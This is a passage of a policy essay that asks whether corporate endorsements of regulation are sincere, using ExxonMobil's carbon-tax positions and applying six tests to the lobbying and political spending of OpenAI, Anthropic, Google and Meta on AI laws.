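ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax may have been this kind of easy endorsement. Its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, publicly backed the tax shortly before Barack Obama became president in January 2009. Obama wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits. *Inside Exxon's playbook*, by Greenpeace UK's investigative unit Unearthed, reports that Tillerson presented the tax as an alternative to Obama's plan. In 2013, after the cap-and-trade bill had failed, Tillerson said he would not support introducing a carbon tax "today". Holder's *New ExxonMobil CEO indicates backing for Paris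 Agreement and carbon tax* reports that his successor, Darren Woods, renewed the company's call for one soon after taking over.

In May 2021 Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist, spoke on Zoom to Greenpeace activists posing as recruiters. He told them that a carbon tax was not going to happen, but that backing it gave Exxon a "talking point" when people asked what it supported. The British broadcaster Channel 4 showed the interview on 30 June. *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy* (Volcovici, 2021) quotes him calling the tax a "nonstarter".

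Exxon rejected this account. Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021) reports that Woods apologised for the remarks and said they in no way represented the company's position. McCoy also apologised and said his statements did not represent Exxon's positions on important policies. Axios' *Exxon boss tries to make amends for covert lobbyist tapes* (2021) reports that on 2 July Woods issued his second statement in three days. In that statement, *Our position on climate policy and carbon pricing*, he called the comments "inaccurate" and said a carbon price was essential to reaching net zero emissions. He added that Exxon was discussing other ways to put a uniform cost on carbon because the tax had met resistance. A spokesman told Unearthed that neither McCoy nor a former colleague, whom the activists had also recorded, had helped develop the company's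 policy.

McCoy may have been exaggerating to impress people he took for recruiters. He also attributed the remark to "the cynical side of me". He could describe how he used the policy in meetings with Congress, but he was a less reliable witness to why Tillerson or Woods had adopted it.

Tillerson's retreat in 2013 is better evidence, because he ran the company and spoke publicly. Someone who sincerely wanted a carbon tax should still have wanted one after the rival plan failed. But he gave another reason, that technology and less intrusive policies could still achieve a good deal, so he may have changed his mind.

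Even if the endorsement was strategic, it seems to have given Exxon little protection by 2021. McCoy complained that, without one large climate bill, the government was regulating the industry piece by piece through drilling leases, pipelines and royalties.

### Six tests

These cases suggest six things to check when a company endorses a rule.

1. It supports a specific text. ExxonMobil could support a carbon tax for years without accepting any particular rate. A company that backs a numbered bill has accepted terms that others can read.
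2. It takes the same position in private lobbying. The NAM praised a compromise in Washington while urging its members to oppose Medicare.
3. Its support survives when passage becomes likely. It should also survive when the threat of a stricter rule disappears, as Exxon's did not in 2013.
4. It accepts verification and penalties. Without them, a company can endorse a duty and then ignore it.
5. It accepts a date. A date removes the gain from delay, provided nobody can easily postpone it.
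6. It spends money in the same direction, including through trade associations and political committees.

Passing one of these tests is only moderate evidence of sincerity. Suppose 80% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones would pass a given test. If a company starts with a 50% chance of being sincere, passing the test raises that chance to 67%, and passing a second, independent test with the same pass rates raises it to 80%.

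But the tests are seldom independent. A company that issues a press release supporting a bill with audits, fines and a start date meets three of them at once, so the results should not count as three separate pieces of evidence.

### Four developers compared

The table applies the tests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as of early December 2026. "Unknown" means there is no clear public evidence either way.

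| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific text | Yes, the Illinois audit law | Yes, the California and Illinois laws | Signed the EU code; support for an American bill unknown | Refused the EU code; support for an American bill unknown |
| Same position in private | Mixed in Europe; mostly unknown in America | Unknown | Sought lighter duties in Europe; unknown in America | Unknown |
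| Survives likely passage | Yes in Illinois | Yes in California and Illinois | Unknown | Unknown |
| Verification and penalties | Yes in Illinois; wanted a voluntary agreement to count in California | Yes in Illinois; sought weaker enforcement in California in 2024 | Accepts an auditor under the White House accord, without penalties | Accepts an auditor under the accord, without penalties |
| A date | Yes in Illinois; none for a slower pace | Yes in state laws; none for its proposed federal law | The accord's deadlines | The accord's deadlines |
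| Money in the same direction | Its president funds opponents of state rules; company spending unknown | Yes, $20 million | Unknown | Funds opponents of strict state rules |

The best evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are sincere is their support for the Illinois bill, now law, that requires outside audits. But they had less to lose by then, since they already expected to work with outside evaluators. Neither has yet faced the same choice on a federal bill.

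Much is unknown about Google and Meta, partly because they have endorsed less. Meta refused to sign the EU code and opposed California's S.B. 1047, so its political spending against strict state rules is consistent with its public position. Its endorsement of the accord is harder to interpret, because a company that wanted no law would also have had good reason to sign.

Google and Meta have long belonged to NetChoice and the CCIA, the trade groups that argued against strict audits and for overriding state laws. An association can take a position that some members dislike, so membership alone doesn't show that either company agreed. Knowing whether they asked the groups to change their position would be more informative, but such requests are rarely public.

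### OpenAI's call for licences

In May 2023 Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could withdraw a licence. The following month TIME reported that OpenAI had argued in a paper to European officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI sent the paper in September 2022, while the officials were still negotiating the AI Act. If they had classified such models as high-risk, OpenAI would have faced the Act's heaviest duties. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to put those duties on whoever used a model for something risky.

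The two positions are compatible. A company could want licences for a few very powerful models and still think it excessive to regulate GPT-3 as strictly as software that screens job applicants. OpenAI also wrote its European paper eight months before the call for licences, and said that policymakers had asked for its views. But Altman asked for strict regulation in Washington, where no licensing bill was close to passage, after his company had sought lighter duties in Brussels, where a law was well advanced.

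In May 2025, with Trump in office, Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By June 2026, his plan for Congress included mandatory review of models. So he supported review before release when the president wanted a law, opposed it when the next president did not, and supported it again after the government had begun to ask for tests.

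This is the kind of variation Broockman looks for, and it counts against reading the 2023 proposal as a settled preference for licences. It doesn't prove that Altman was insincere in 2023. AI models changed enough between 2023 and 2026 to give anyone good reason to revise their view of AI policy, and a mandatory review can be much less restrictive than a licence. It would help to know whether OpenAI's internal advice changed before the politics did, but the company's internal documents on this are not public.

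### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards. It removed that promise in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

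In Fearon's terms, the original pledge was an attempt to tie Anthropic's hands. But Anthropic could rewrite the policy itself, so the main penalty for dropping the pledge was bad publicity. The pledge also demanded little in 2023, when a pause seemed a long way off. An insincere company could have made the same promise, benefited from the good reputation for more than two years and withdrawn it when it was about to become burdensome.

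Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. That is a reasonable objection to pausing alone, but it was just as true in 2023. The change of policy could mean that Anthropic learned its rivals would not follow, or that it became less willing to lose ground to them.

The episode is better evidence about Anthropic's voluntary promises than about its support for laws. A company that would be badly hurt by stopping alone has a good reason to want a law that stops everyone. A company that merely wanted to keep going could give the same reason, and could safely ask for such a law while one had little chance of passing. It is hard to tell whether Amodei's November 2026 proposal for a mandatory wait between generations of models is sincere, because Trump opposes a slowdown and could veto the bill.

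Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait is stronger evidence of sincere agreement than the proposal, since it restricts what the company does now. But Anthropic can end the wait, as it ended the pledge to pause.

### Money in politics

In August 2025 investors and technology executives started Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in promised funding. It supports candidates who favour a single national AI policy and opposes many state rules. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta started its own political committees the same year to support candidates who favour lighter state regulation of AI.

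Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Twelve days later, it dropped its pledge to pause, removing a voluntary limit on itself after paying to make binding rules more likely.

Anthropic's gift is better evidence of sincerity than a pledge of the same cost would be, because it helps elect people who might pass a law sooner, which would work against Anthropic if it secretly wanted a delay. But Anthropic may also expect a law to hurt its rivals more than itself, or it may value the goodwill of the legislators it helps. In either case, it could sincerely want a law and still try to weaken the parts that would hurt it.

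Brockman's money is harder to attribute to OpenAI because he gave it personally, OpenAI later supported the Illinois audit law, and people inside a company can disagree. But a company's president has more influence over its policy than most employees, so a legislator negotiating with OpenAI would be right to ask which position it will defend if a federal bill comes close to passing.

Exxon's case also raises the problem of whose statements represent the company. Counting every employee's remark as company policy would make any large company look insincere, but counting only official statements would miss a company that says one thing through its chief executive and another through its lobbyists. A fair compromise is to give the most weight to acts that the board or chief executive authorised, and to look for a pattern before relying on what one lobbyist said.

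### When a company opposes part of a bill

Companies can also have good reasons to reject a clause in a bill they support. Bullock, who clearly wants a law, opposed the June 2026 House draft because its preemption clause was vague.

When a company objects to a rule, the replacement it suggests helps show whether its support is sincere. Suppose a bill requires an audit every six months and a developer objects that the work takes eight months. Proposing a yearly audit, with the same fines and an independent auditor, would keep most of the duty, while proposing that developers consider an audit when appropriate would remove it. As in the disarmament talks, whether the company finds a new objection after legislators accept its change is even more informative.

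Anthropic's conduct over S.B. 1047 gives a mixed result on this test. One change it asked for would have weakened the bill's ability to prevent a disaster by narrowing the power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. But Anthropic became more supportive after legislators made many of its requested changes, though it did not fully endorse the bill. OpenAI's request that a voluntary federal agreement count as compliance with S.B. 53 does worse, because the agreement would have carried no penalty.

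### Sincere support can still cause delay

The tests assess whether a company is sincere, not whether its endorsement delays regulation. The European carmakers may have meant their promise on emissions, and it still might have delayed regulation by up to eight years. Officials waited because they thought the promise might work. An obviously insincere promise might have caused less delay, since fewer officials would have relied on it.

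A strategic endorsement can also help produce a stronger law, as the plans from Byrnes and the AMA did in 1965. Mills could use them to strengthen the law because after the election there were enough votes to pass one, and his committee controlled the text.

A legislator doesn't always have to decide whether a company is sincere. The company's motive matters much less if she can write its offer into a bill with a start date and penalties, and has the votes to pass it. She needs to judge the motive when she is considering giving a voluntary promise time to work, or when the company's support could decide whether the bill passes.
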